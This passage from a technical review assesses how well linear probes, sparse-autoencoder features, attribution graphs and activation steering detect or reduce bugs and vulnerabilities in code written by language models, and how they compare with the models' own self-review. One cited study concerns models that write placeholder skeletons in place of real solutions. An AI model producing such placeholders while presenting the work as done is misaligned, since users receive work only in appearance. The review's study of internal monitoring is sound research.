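In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) narrowed the task further by training a separate linear probe for each of nine weakness types in Python and C. The probes averaged 69% accuracy on Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, 79% on the 7B version and 82% on the 14B version, where guessing would score 50%. Each probe had only about 50 to 150 training examples. They drew their training and test functions at random and do not describe keeping repositories separate, so similar code from one project may have appeared in both.

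The text before the function also affected the probe's performance. Yu and colleagues put examples of vulnerable and secure code in the prompt, and without them the 7B model's probe dropped from 79% to 68%. How well a linear probe can detect a flaw therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model's training. Melo and colleagues gave their models the code without any such context.

*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) is the most demanding test of single functions. It uses three recent open models, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and PrimeVul, a dataset covering 121 weakness types in C and C++. The prompt includes warnings from a static analyser and information about the surrounding project. The probe reads the activations for every token of the function at four layers and learns how much weight to give each token. It is trained on 3,789 pairs but judges each test function separately.

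On 435 test pairs, the probe classified 59% to 60% of functions correctly and wrongly flagged about 40% of the secure ones. VulTriage, a system that reasons about each function in several steps, was about as accurate with GLM-5.3-Flash (59%) but took six minutes per function, compared with about a second for the probe. The similar accuracy suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the benchmark, where labels may be inaccurate or vulnerabilities may not be visible in the function alone.

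For GLM-5.3-Flash, the probe labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and reversed the labels in 2.3%. It gave both versions the same label in the remaining three quarters. When it gave them different labels, it was right about nine times out of ten, similar to the paired results of Melo and colleagues. Lbath and Amini take the small number of reversals as a sign that the probe responds to the vulnerability rather than to surface features. The result rules out features that both versions share as an explanation, but not length or other traces of a fix.

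Melo and colleagues suggest that methods trained on comparisons would work better for these models. Lbath and Amini's training objective already includes a comparison that rewards the probe for scoring a vulnerable function higher than its fixed version. Removing this comparison, or making any of several other small design changes, lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

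Newer code was harder to classify. For GLM-5.3-Flash, accuracy fell from 66% in cross-validation to 60% on the test set, which contains later vulnerabilities. Keeping projects separate in cross-validation lowered accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, so the probes generalized better to unfamiliar projects than to the newer test set.

| Study | Code | Single functions | Vulnerable version against its fix |
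|---|---|---|---|
| Wiryadi, familiar types | Python | AUC 0.77–0.85 | Not the main test |
| Wiryadi, unseen types | Python | No threshold yet | 61–67% |
| Yu and colleagues | Python and C, one probe per type | 69–82% accuracy | Not tested |
| Melo and colleagues | C | AUC up to 0.65 | 87–88% (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | C and C++ | Not tested | 78% at similar length |
| Lbath and Amini | C and C++ | 59–60% accuracy | About 90% of the pairs it separates |

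In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to predict two measures of code complexity: the number of independent paths through a function, and a difficulty score based on the variety of its operands. The probes did not classify vulnerabilities in C and C++, as Wiryadi's citation of the paper also claims. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used the results to decide how many layers they could remove from a model before training it to detect vulnerabilities. They report 86.9% accuracy for the shortened model after that training, which does not show that a probe can find vulnerabilities in an unchanged model's hidden states.

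### Where in the program the signal appears

A score for each token could help a developer locate the flaw. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) built such a score from a single direction in the model's activations, which they call a security concept vector.

To compute the vector *v*, they put a secure and an insecure version of the same program, labelled A and B, in one prompt and asked the model to choose. They then added each answer to the prompt in turn and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. The vector is the mean difference between the states for the secure and insecure answers.

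The secure version was A in about half of the prompts and B in the rest, so that the vector would not represent one of the letters. About 50 prompts were enough for a stable result.

To score a token in a new program, Wendlinger and colleagues took its hidden state *h*ₜ at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and computed the cosine similarity:

cos(*v*, *h*ₜ) = ( *v* · *h*ₜ ) / ( |*v*| |*h*ₜ| )

This score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers illustrate it with two functions that store passwords. One is secure, while the other uses MD5, an outdated algorithm that makes stolen passwords easy to recover. The three highest-scoring tokens were all in the secure function, and the three lowest-scoring were all in the MD5 function.

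Wendlinger and colleagues conclude from such scores that models are often "aware" of a flaw as they write it. One illustrated pair is too little evidence for "often", and they report no token-level AUC for a larger set of programs. MD5 is also an easy case, because its name appears in many security warnings. A better test would include harmless uses of MD5, such as checking a downloaded file for accidental damage. If those tokens scored just as low, the vector would be responding to the name rather than to a vulnerability.

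A missing check is harder to locate than a bad function call because the check could still appear later in the code. The flaw becomes definite only when the program uses the unchecked input, for instance by unpacking an archive. A token score could flag the flaw no earlier than that line, even if the repair belongs several lines above it.

Results over whole datasets support the idea that the signal is local, though they do not show which tokens carry it. When Lbath and Amini replaced their learned token weights with a plain average, accuracy fell by 4.2 points. For Melo and colleagues, averaging over all tokens gave an AUC 0.117 higher than using only the last token. A probe applied only to the end of a function may miss much of the information about security.

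The security vectors of Wendlinger and colleagues also suggest that security and correctness are partly separate in the hidden states. The researchers computed a vector for functional correctness in the same way, from working programs and copies with subtle bugs. Its cosine similarity to the Python security vector was below 0.1 in two general-purpose Llama models and between 0.19 and 0.44 in three code models. By comparison, security vectors from different programming languages had similarities of 0.58 to 0.95 with each other. A probe trained to predict test results may therefore detect vulnerabilities poorly, especially in a general-purpose model.

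Probes on hidden states distinguish types of flaw better than they detect whether a flaw is present. Melo and colleagues trained probes to tell two weakness types apart, using only vulnerable functions, and got a median AUC of 0.88. But a probe could do this by recognising what the function is for, since code that builds SQL queries looks very different from code that manages memory.

### The model's own code

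Nearly all of these results come from models reading code that people wrote. A model has the same hidden states whether it reads or writes a given text, but the code it writes could contain different flaws. It may avoid the mistakes that its hidden states reveal most clearly. If so, the mistakes that remain in its code would be harder to detect than those in a public database.

Two of the studies use programs written by the models being probed. Vu and colleagues' AUTOPROBE took its security labels from static analysers. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* used better labels, based on security tests. Its probes predicted whether a program would both work and be secure, with AUCs of 0.83 for command injection and 0.78 for SQL injection.

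That combined label makes it hard to isolate security, because a program that does not work counts as a failure even if it has no security flaw. For flaws in handling outside input, the probes were almost as good at predicting whether a program would work as they were at predicting the combined label, so most of their success on the combined label could come from predicting whether programs work.

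Yu and colleagues use their probes during code generation to decide when to steer the model towards safer code, but they measured the probes' accuracy on existing functions. Wiryadi leaves testing on the output of coding agents to future work.

A direct test would have a model write many programs for the same task, keep those that work, and use security tests to sort them into secure and vulnerable. A probe that ranked these programs correctly within each task could not be relying on task difficulty or on whether the code worked. None of these studies reports such a test, so it remains unknown how well a probe can use hidden states to distinguish a model's secure programs from its vulnerable ones when both work.

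## Whether the model uses the signal when it writes

A probe can succeed even if the signal it reads has no influence on the code. If hidden states differ between programs that check their input and programs that don't, the difference might affect which tokens come next, or it might only be a by-product of the code written so far. To find out, researchers change the hidden states during generation and measure the effect on the programs.

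### Adding or removing a direction

The most common intervention is steering, which adds a vector *v* to the hidden state *h* at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v*

The number *α* sets the strength of the change, and a negative *α* reverses its direction. Later layers use the altered state, so the model can write a different program even though its weights and prompt stay the same.

Another intervention removes whatever the hidden state contains along *v*. If *v* has length 1, the formula is

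*h*′ = *h* − ( *h* · *v* ) *v*

With *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), steering at a strength of 2 gives (5, 4), and removal gives (0, 4).

If steering raises the pass rate, the direction affects the output. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction as a judgment about bugs, because the added vector may create hidden states that never occur otherwise. Removing the direction is a more direct test, because if the signal normally keeps bugs out of the code, removing it should lead to more bugs. But programs are easy to break, so many kinds of damage to the activations lower the pass rate. Both tests therefore need a control, such as a random vector of the same length.

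### Sparse-autoencoder features for correctness

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried both interventions on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used directions from a sparse autoencoder, the type of network PtTrust uses to compress hidden states.

Models seem to represent more properties than a hidden state has coordinates, so one coordinate may respond to Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these properties by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a long list, which here has about eight times as many vectors as the hidden state has coordinates. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and its activation is the amount of its vector in the sum. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property.

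The model made one attempt at each of 1,000 MBPP problems and passed 29.9%. Tahimic and Cheng recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, and used half of the problems to select features. To predict correctness, they chose the features with the largest t-statistic, which compares a feature's mean activation *μ* for correct and incorrect programs with the spread *σ* of its values:

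*t* = ( *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ ) / √( *σ*₁²/*n*₁ + *σ*₀²/*n*₀ )

The subscript 1 stands for correct programs and 0 for incorrect ones, and *n* is the number of programs. Features for steering were chosen by how much more often they were active for one class than for the other. The best feature for correct programs was active 22 percentage points more often when the program passed.

The search covered roughly 400,000 features in 26 layers. If none of them were related to correctness, the largest t-statistic would still be about 4.7 by chance, so the two selected features' values of 5.1 and 5.7 are weaker evidence than they seem. On other problems, both features had an AUC of only about 0.6.

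Tahimic and Cheng nevertheless conclude from the large difference between the two features' F1 scores that models detect errors reliably but have no comparable signal for correct code. The last column of the table gives the F1 of a classifier that always predicts the feature's class, calculated from the 29.9% pass rate.

| Feature predicts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
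| Incorrect code | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Correct code | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The asymmetry comes from the base rate. The feature for incorrect code flags about 98% of programs and does no better than calling everything incorrect. The feature for correct code, which the researchers regard as the one that failed, is the only one that does better than its baseline, which is calling everything correct. When they made the model's sampling more random, the F1 for incorrect code rose to 0.986, which they take as a sign of robust error detection. Calling everything incorrect would score the same if 97% of the programs failed, and very random sampling makes code fail more often.

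### Steering towards correct code

Adding the feature for correct code repaired 4.0% of the failing programs and broke 14.7% of the passing ones. That is 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 programs. In one repair, a function meant to count the characters in a string returned zero for every character before steering and the correct counts afterward.

Some repairs may be luck, since any disturbance makes the model write a different program, which sometimes passes. In a separate experiment, removing an unrelated control feature repaired 5.5% of the failing programs, more than steering did.

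Tahimic and Cheng suggest limiting the damage by steering only when the other feature predicts an error. But a feature that flags 98% of programs would trigger steering on almost all of them.

Steering with the feature selected for incorrect code made the model repeat the digit 8. The tokens this feature promotes most are mainly variants of "eight", so it represents a number rather than bugs.

Steering also fails with a direction that separates correct from incorrect programs much better. Miglani and colleagues fitted a mean-difference direction for DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model, and used it to steer the model in both directions:

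| Intervention | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions (average of ten) | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

The direction affects the output, because random vectors of the same length did almost no harm. But pushing towards "passing" did not repair programs. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict is too coarse for repair, because one program needs a different loop condition and another needs a missing update, yet both are labelled "fail".

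They also added random noise to the hidden states. The probe's AUC fell, but the pass rate stayed fairly stable over the range they tested. This is evidence that the model doesn't depend on the signal in a form that a linear probe can read to write working code.

Even a nearly perfect probe may not help a model write better code. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026), which studies models that write placeholders instead of solutions, used a probe with an AUC of about 0.99 to decide when to edit the hidden states. The pass rate on 148 hard BigCodeBench tasks rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about two tasks, which was not statistically significant.

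### Removing a feature

Tahimic and Cheng removed the feature for correct code by changing the model's weights so that no layer could write that feature's vector into the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had passed, while removing the control feature broke 19.0%.

The paper concludes that the feature is necessary for generating code. The altered model's output supports that claim, but not the stronger claim that the model uses the feature to avoid bugs. The altered model wrote comments or nothing at all, rather than programs with subtle mistakes. The feature also mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comments, so it may only help the model start writing code in the right format.

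The control is also weak, because its feature comes from the first layer, while the feature for correct code comes from layer 16. A fairer control would be a layer 16 feature that is active on code just as often.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports a similar problem with features for the roles that variables play in a program. Removing such a feature often removed the role from the code, but the effect was not very specific, and many more programs failed their tests.

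### CodeCircuit: tracing the computation behind each line

A probe reads a hidden state but doesn't show how the model computed it or how the model then uses it. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal parts contribute to its next token.

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. To build the graph, CodeCircuit replaces the feed-forward parts with transcoders. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, and each one reproduces a feed-forward part's output as a sum of a few features.

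The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the candidates for the next token, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. An edge from node *i* to a later node *j* has the weight

*w*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ ( *r*ⱼ · *J*ᵢⱼ *o*ᵢ )

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of node *i*, *o*ᵢ is the vector it writes into the residual stream, and *r*ⱼ is the vector that node *j* responds to. The matrix *J*ᵢⱼ describes how the layers in between transform the signal. CodeCircuit computes this matrix with the attention pattern held fixed so that the contributions can be summed. It then discards nodes with little influence on the output.

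He and colleagues built a graph for each line that Gemma 2 2B wrote for MBPP problems in Python, Java and C++. They summarised each graph with numbers such as the count of active features, the total influence of the error nodes, the density of the connections and the importance of the busiest node. They trained decision trees on these numbers to predict whether the line was correct. The number of active features, for example, differed by about half a standard deviation between correct and incorrect lines.

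| Language | AUC of CodeCircuit | Best untrained baseline | Trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59–0.62 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57–0.59 |

At these AUCs, a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty lines would also flag 78% to 81% of the correct ones. Most of the advantage over the baselines disappears in transfer between languages, though He et al. see that transfer as evidence of universal error patterns.

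None of the baselines, such as the model's confidence in its next token, was trained on labelled lines, so CodeCircuit's advantage could come from training on labels rather than from the graphs. CodeCircuit doesn't compare its method with a plain linear probe on the hidden state at the same token, which would need far less compute.

The labels create another problem. GPT-4o marked each line as correct or incorrect and was told to count every line after the first mistake as incorrect, so later lines are labeled incorrect more often, whatever they contain. The graph covers all the text up to the current line, so the number of active features should grow as the program gets longer. A classifier could therefore score well just by estimating how far into the program a line is. This might also explain why the AUC rose from about 0.80 to 0.92 for longer programs, which He and colleagues attribute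 to richer internal activity.

Their causal evidence is one detailed example. In a binary search, the model wrote `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, a mistake that can cause an endless loop. The researchers used the graph to find a feature in the middle layers, and when they set it to zero, the model wrote the correct line. This shows that one feature can determine whether the model writes a bug or working code. The researchers mention other successes but give no success rate, and they don't compare the result with switching off other features.

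### Steering towards secure code

Steering has worked better for security than for general correctness. Yu and colleagues combine it with their probes for nine types of weakness. At each token, the hidden state *s* changes only if the probe for weakness *j* classifies it as vulnerable:

*s* ← *s* + *α*(*t*) · Δ*s*ⱼ

The correction Δ*s*ⱼ points from vulnerable to secure code. The factor *α*(*t*) shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens written so far, because repeated corrections would otherwise build up. The researchers computed the correction in four ways, including the mean difference and the probe's weights, and tested each on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The ranges in the table cover all four methods.

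| Model | Secure, before | Secure, after | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 83.8% | 83.3–85.0% | 70.2% | 70.8–74.5% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 82.9–85.7% | 79.9% | 81.2–82.0% |
| 14B | 87.8% | 87.5–88.5% | 78.9% | 78.3–82.0% |

Security improved clearly only for the 7B model. The HumanEval pass rate also mostly rose, though a gain of 2 points is only three or four problems. Without the shrinking factor, the 7B model's pass rate fell to 69.6% in one version of the method, and without the probe deciding when to intervene, it fell to 77.0%. Corrections from the 14B code model made a general-purpose model of the same size worse on both measures, with security falling from 63.6% to 58.2%.

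In the reverse test, Yu and colleagues pushed the 7B model towards vulnerable code, but two of the four methods made its code more secure, one of them by 3.6 points. They suggest that the corrections for different weaknesses partly cancelled out, because this test applied them all at once. Alternatively, some of the gain in security may come from disturbing the model rather than from the direction of the push.

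They also measured security and functionality on different tasks, so the results don't show how many programs were both secure and working.

Wendlinger and colleagues tested each program for both function and security, using 91 prompts in Python, C and C++. They added their security concept vector to every token, including prompt tokens, at a single layer. The table gives the percentage of programs that worked and the percentage that both worked and were secure.

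| Model | Working: unsteered | Working: towards secure | Both: towards insecure | Both: unsteered | Both: towards secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 53.1 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2 | 76.5 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 | 84.4 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| Code Llama 7B | 68.1 | 65.7 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
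| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

Steering towards security raised the share of secure, working programs for all six models, by 1 to 8 percentage points. With random vectors of the same length, 49.0% of Llama 3.1's programs were secure and working, slightly fewer than without steering, so the vector's direction matters. When steering towards security was three times as strong, only 48.4% of Llama 3.1's programs were secure and working, although its code looked more secure when the researchers ignored whether it worked.

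Wendlinger and colleagues present these gains alongside their claim that models are often "aware" of vulnerabilities as they write them. A simpler explanation is that steering makes some function calls more probable than others. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that a mean-difference vector can shift a model from one programming language or library to another, sometimes against the prompt's instructions. Such a shift doesn't imply that the model judged the first library to be faulty, and steering may likewise lead a model to choose a secure function without judging the insecure one to be faulty.

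Cryptography gives the clearest examples of such choices. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 pairs of programs that differ in one decision, such as whether to use SHA-256 or the outdated SHA-1. They scaled all the difference vectors to the same length and applied PCA without centring, which keeps the shift that the pairs share. Adding one direction per model raised the share of secure choices by 5 to 15 points in five models.

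The difference vectors for the same mistake in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with only 0.10 to 0.13 for different mistakes in the same language. If the models had a single internal representation of "insecure", the vectors for different mistakes should have been more similar. The models therefore seem to represent these decisions largely separately, with a small common part that is still enough for steering.

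### Where a flaw is readable and where it arises

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, directly tested whether the parts of a model that reveal a flaw also influence that flaw. They studied attention heads, the units within each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them.

The researchers sampled secure and vulnerable programs from the model for the same prompts, covering five types of flaw. Probes on whole layers classified 71% to 87% of these programs correctly. That is a good result for a model's own code, though these figures may be too high if programs for the same task appeared in both the training and validation data.

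For each type of flaw, they took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes and switched them off one at a time. They measured how this changed the margin

*δ* = log P(secure program) − log P(vulnerable program)

with each log-probability averaged over the program's tokens. If the margin shrinks, the head normally favours the secure version.

A head's probe accuracy was almost unrelated to its influence. The rank correlation was between −0.07 and 0.02, and the most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th out of 256 for probe accuracy. The correlation might be stronger across all 1,024 heads, because the test left out those with the least accurate probes. Switching off one head at a time also misses effects that several heads produce together.

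Yan and Yao then steered the heads with the most accurate probes and, separately, the heads with the most influence. In a third version, DuoSteer, they added a second vector for functional correctness at the heads that influence correctness. Each cell gives the percentage of vulnerable programs, then the percentage of working ones.

| Flaw | Unsteered | Most accurate probes | Most influential heads | DuoSteer |
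|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

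For every type of flaw, steering the influential heads left fewer vulnerable programs than steering the heads with the most accurate probes. Steering the influential heads also reduced vulnerabilities compared with no steering for the four types other than certificate checks, but it left fewer working programs for those four types. DuoSteer recovered much of that loss. The figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best settings using the same 51 to 70 questions per flaw on which they report results. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the programs worked. In the unit tests for cross-site scripting, DuoSteer lowered the pass rate by 7.9 points.

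Probes on whole layers could distinguish programs with path traversal flaws from secure ones, but none of the steering methods that targeted attention heads reduced the flaw without a larger loss of working code.

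## Probes compared with the model's review of its own code

A developer who suspects a bug can also ask the model that wrote the program to review it. This requires no labels, training or access to hidden states, so a probe is worth building only if it detects bugs better. In most published comparisons it does, but the margin depends on how the researchers prompted the model and what data they used to train the probe.

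### The alternatives to a probe

The simplest alternative is the log-likelihood of the code, averaged over its *n* tokens:

*LL* = (1/*n*) Σₜ log P(token *t* | task and earlier tokens)

Average log-likelihood measures how predictable a program is to the model. It differs from self-review, which asks the model whether its code is correct. Dividing the total log-likelihood by the number of tokens, *n*, keeps long programs from scoring lower just for being longer. An average of −0.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of e^−0.2 = 0.82, and an average of −0.5 to 0.61.

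Self-review takes several forms. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues asked models to rate a program's correctness on seven levels from "very low" to "very high". They converted each rating to a number from −1 to 1 and weighted it by the probability of the answer. They also asked a true-or-false question and used the probability of "True" as the score. The probability is more informative than the answer alone because it can rank two programs that both get "True", such as one at 0.6 and one at 0.9. Other researchers use only the model's written verdict, with or without reasoning before it.

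Some studies also ask a second, stronger model to judge the code. This is a useful benchmark for a probe, but it doesn't test the model's review of its own code.

Even the first model's verdict is self-review only if that model wrote the program. The models reviewed code written by people or by other models in Wiryadi's security tests and in the four-way choice between a reference solution and three failed attempts.

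### Choosing among four programs

The table gives the percentage of questions in which each method picked the correct program. The directions come from pairs in the same benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Log-likelihood | Seven-level scale | Probability of "True" | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 51.1 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0 | 38.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
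| BigCodeBench, Code Llama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 50.3 |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 6.4 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 56.3 |
| HumanEval, Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder | 36.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 60.7 |
| HumanEval, Code Llama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 9.9 | 44.0 |

Random picks in the experiment happened to do a little better than the expected 25%, with 27.5% on BigCodeBench and 30.6% on HumanEval.

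On BigCodeBench, the direction beat the better form of self-review by 13 to 29 points. Only Qwen's self-review was clearly better than guessing on BigCodeBench, but it was far worse than guessing on HumanEval.

Some of the self-review scores may reflect a prompt that didn't work. With the true-or-false question on BigCodeBench, Mistral and Code Llama had the same accuracy, 23.7%, and it did not vary across ten test splits. Most likely, each model gave all four programs the same score and a fixed rule broke the ties. If so, the 23.7% doesn't measure how well these models can judge code.

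### Why the most probable program is usually wrong

On BigCodeBench, log-likelihood does far worse than guessing because the reference solutions are less predictable to the models than other models' code. This is probably because language models learn from similar collections of code and write by choosing probable tokens, so one model's program is usually predictable to another. The reference solutions were not written this way, and an unusual variable name or a compact expression lowers a solution's average log-likelihood whether or not the code works. If every model-written program averaged −0.3 and every reference solution −0.5, log-likelihood would never pick the reference solution, even if correct and incorrect programs by the same author were equally probable.

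Scores on HumanEval are closer to chance, perhaps because the small models that wrote the failed attempts sampled fairly randomly, which makes code less predictable. HumanEval's reference solutions are also old and widely copied, so the four models may have seen them in training.

If authorship is the cause, the effect should disappear when one model writes all the candidates. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had each model rank ten of its own attempts, which tests this. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the top-ranked attempt passed, averaged over the four models. RankEF is a separate model trained on the results of running code.

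| Method | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.7 | 4.6 |
| Log-likelihood | 57.5 | 4.4 |
| Seven-level scale | 36.8 | 4.0 |
| Probability of "True" | 38.6 | 4.3 |
| Direction, same benchmark | 56.4 | 3.5 |
| Direction, MBPP+ | 41.1 | 5.2 |
| Direction, synthetic tasks | 59.5 | 5.5 |
| RankEF | 56.6 | 5.4 |

Log-likelihood is no longer far below chance on BigCodeBench, which supports the authorship explanation. On HumanEval, it did slightly better than the direction from the same benchmark, even though it uses no labels.

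In this experiment, which resembles a developer choosing among a model's attempts, the direction no longer has a large lead over the alternatives. The paper still reports that the direction beats them, mainly by comparing them with whichever of the three directions did best for each model, a choice a developer could not make without test results. The synthetic direction has the best averages, but its lead over log-likelihood on HumanEval is only two or three tasks out of 121.

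When Qwen reviewed its own HumanEval solutions, the attempt it rated highest passed in about 25% of tasks, compared with 64.5% for a randomly chosen attempt, so its ratings systematically favoured incorrect code.

### OPENIA against its own models and o4-mini

Bui and colleagues asked each of their five code models whether its own programs were correct. They also asked o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the same question. The table compares the accuracy of these verdicts with that of the OPENIA probe, which was trained on MBPP for the HumanEval results.

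| Model that wrote the code | HumanEval: own verdict | o4-mini | OPENIA | DevEval: own verdict | o4-mini | OPENIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Magicoder 7B | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

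The probe beat the models' own verdicts in every row, but three of the five models seem to have given every HumanEval program the same verdict. A judge that does this has an accuracy of *p* and a weighted precision of *p*², where *p* is the share of programs for which that verdict is correct. 61% of Code Llama 7B's programs failed, and its verdicts have an accuracy of 0.61 and a weighted precision of 0.37 (about 0.61²), which matches a judge that rejected every program. Magicoder's figures also match a judge that rejected every program, and Code Llama 13B's match one that accepted every program.

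Bui and colleagues attribute the poor verdicts to overconfidence, since models often call their own incorrect code correct. This explanation fits Code Llama 13B but not the two models that rejected everything. More likely, these small models, all released in 2023, could not usefully answer the question.

The claimed threefold improvement on repository code comes from DeepSeek Coder 1.3B on DevEval, where OPENIA scored a weighted F1 of 0.83 and the model's verdicts on its own code scored 0.27. About 88% of the model's programs fail, but it judged most of its programs correct. Labeling every program incorrect would also triple the model's score, to about 0.82, so the improvement mostly reflects the model's poor verdicts and is little evidence that the probe works well.

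A more capable judge is harder for the probe to beat. On HumanEval, o4-mini was right 93% to 97% of the time, far more often than the probe. HumanEval's problems are simple and well known, which probably helped. When the test tasks came from the same benchmarks as the probe's training tasks, o4-mini's accuracy fell to between 75% and 86%. It was then more accurate than the probe for two of the five code models, tied for one and less accurate for the other two.

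On DevEval, o4-mini was less accurate than OPENIA for four of the five models, but for all five it was also less accurate than labeling every program incorrect. OPENIA learned from its training labels that most DevEval programs fail, and o4-mini was not given this information. For four of the models, o4-mini's weighted precision was at least as high as OPENIA's, so its verdicts may be just as informative about which programs work.

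### One word for two functions

For security, Wiryadi compared each probe with the same model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether a function contains a vulnerability. The task was to rank the 147 vulnerable functions of unfamiliar types above their fixes. The prompted columns use the model's probability of answering "yes", and all figures are percentages.

| Model | No examples | A few examples | Chain of thought | Probe |
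|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 33.6 | 35.4 | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8 | 44.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| Devstral Small | 48.6 | 45.6 | 53.1 | 66.9 |

The probe did better than the model's own review in every comparison. Its lead was statistically significant for three models when the prompt had no examples and for four models when it had a few examples. With chain of thought, where the model reasons step by step before answering, the lead was significant only for DeepSeek Coder.

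The models' written verdicts were much less useful for ranking. The models gave the vulnerable function and its fix the same verdict in 90% to 97% of pairs when prompted without examples, and in 72% to 86% with chain of thought. Across all prompts, they labelled both functions correctly in only 1% to 13% of pairs.

Wiryadi concludes that the activations contain a signal that the model's answer doesn't reflect. But part of the contrast comes from comparing a continuous score with a single word. The model gives two similar functions different verdicts only if its probability of "yes" is above 50% for one and below 50% for the other. A probe with a threshold has the same problem, and the one that Lbath and Amini trained for C and C++ gave both versions the same label in about three quarters of pairs. It is fairer to compare the probe with the model's probability of "yes", and that gap is 3 to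 16 points with chain of thought.

DeepSeek Coder's score ranks only 33.6% of pairs correctly, but reversing it would rank about two thirds correctly, which is more than the probe's 60.8%. Someone who only asks the model wouldn't know to reverse the score. The probe learns the right direction from its training labels, and a few dozen labelled pairs might be enough to correct the prompted score as well. DeepSeek Coder gave no verdict for 16% of the functions without examples, so its figure is based on fewer pairs than the others.

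### Newer models and unfamiliar code

Campos and colleagues give the best comparison for functional correctness, because Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b reviewed their own programs, and both the probe and the review produced a continuous score. In the review, each model answered "yes" or "no" in a single token, without reasoning. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether a program passes its tests. An arrow means the probe was trained on the first benchmark and tested on the second.

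| Test | Qwen3-Coder: "yes" | Qwen3-Coder: probe | gpt-oss: "yes" | gpt-oss: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Same programming language | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| New programming language | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
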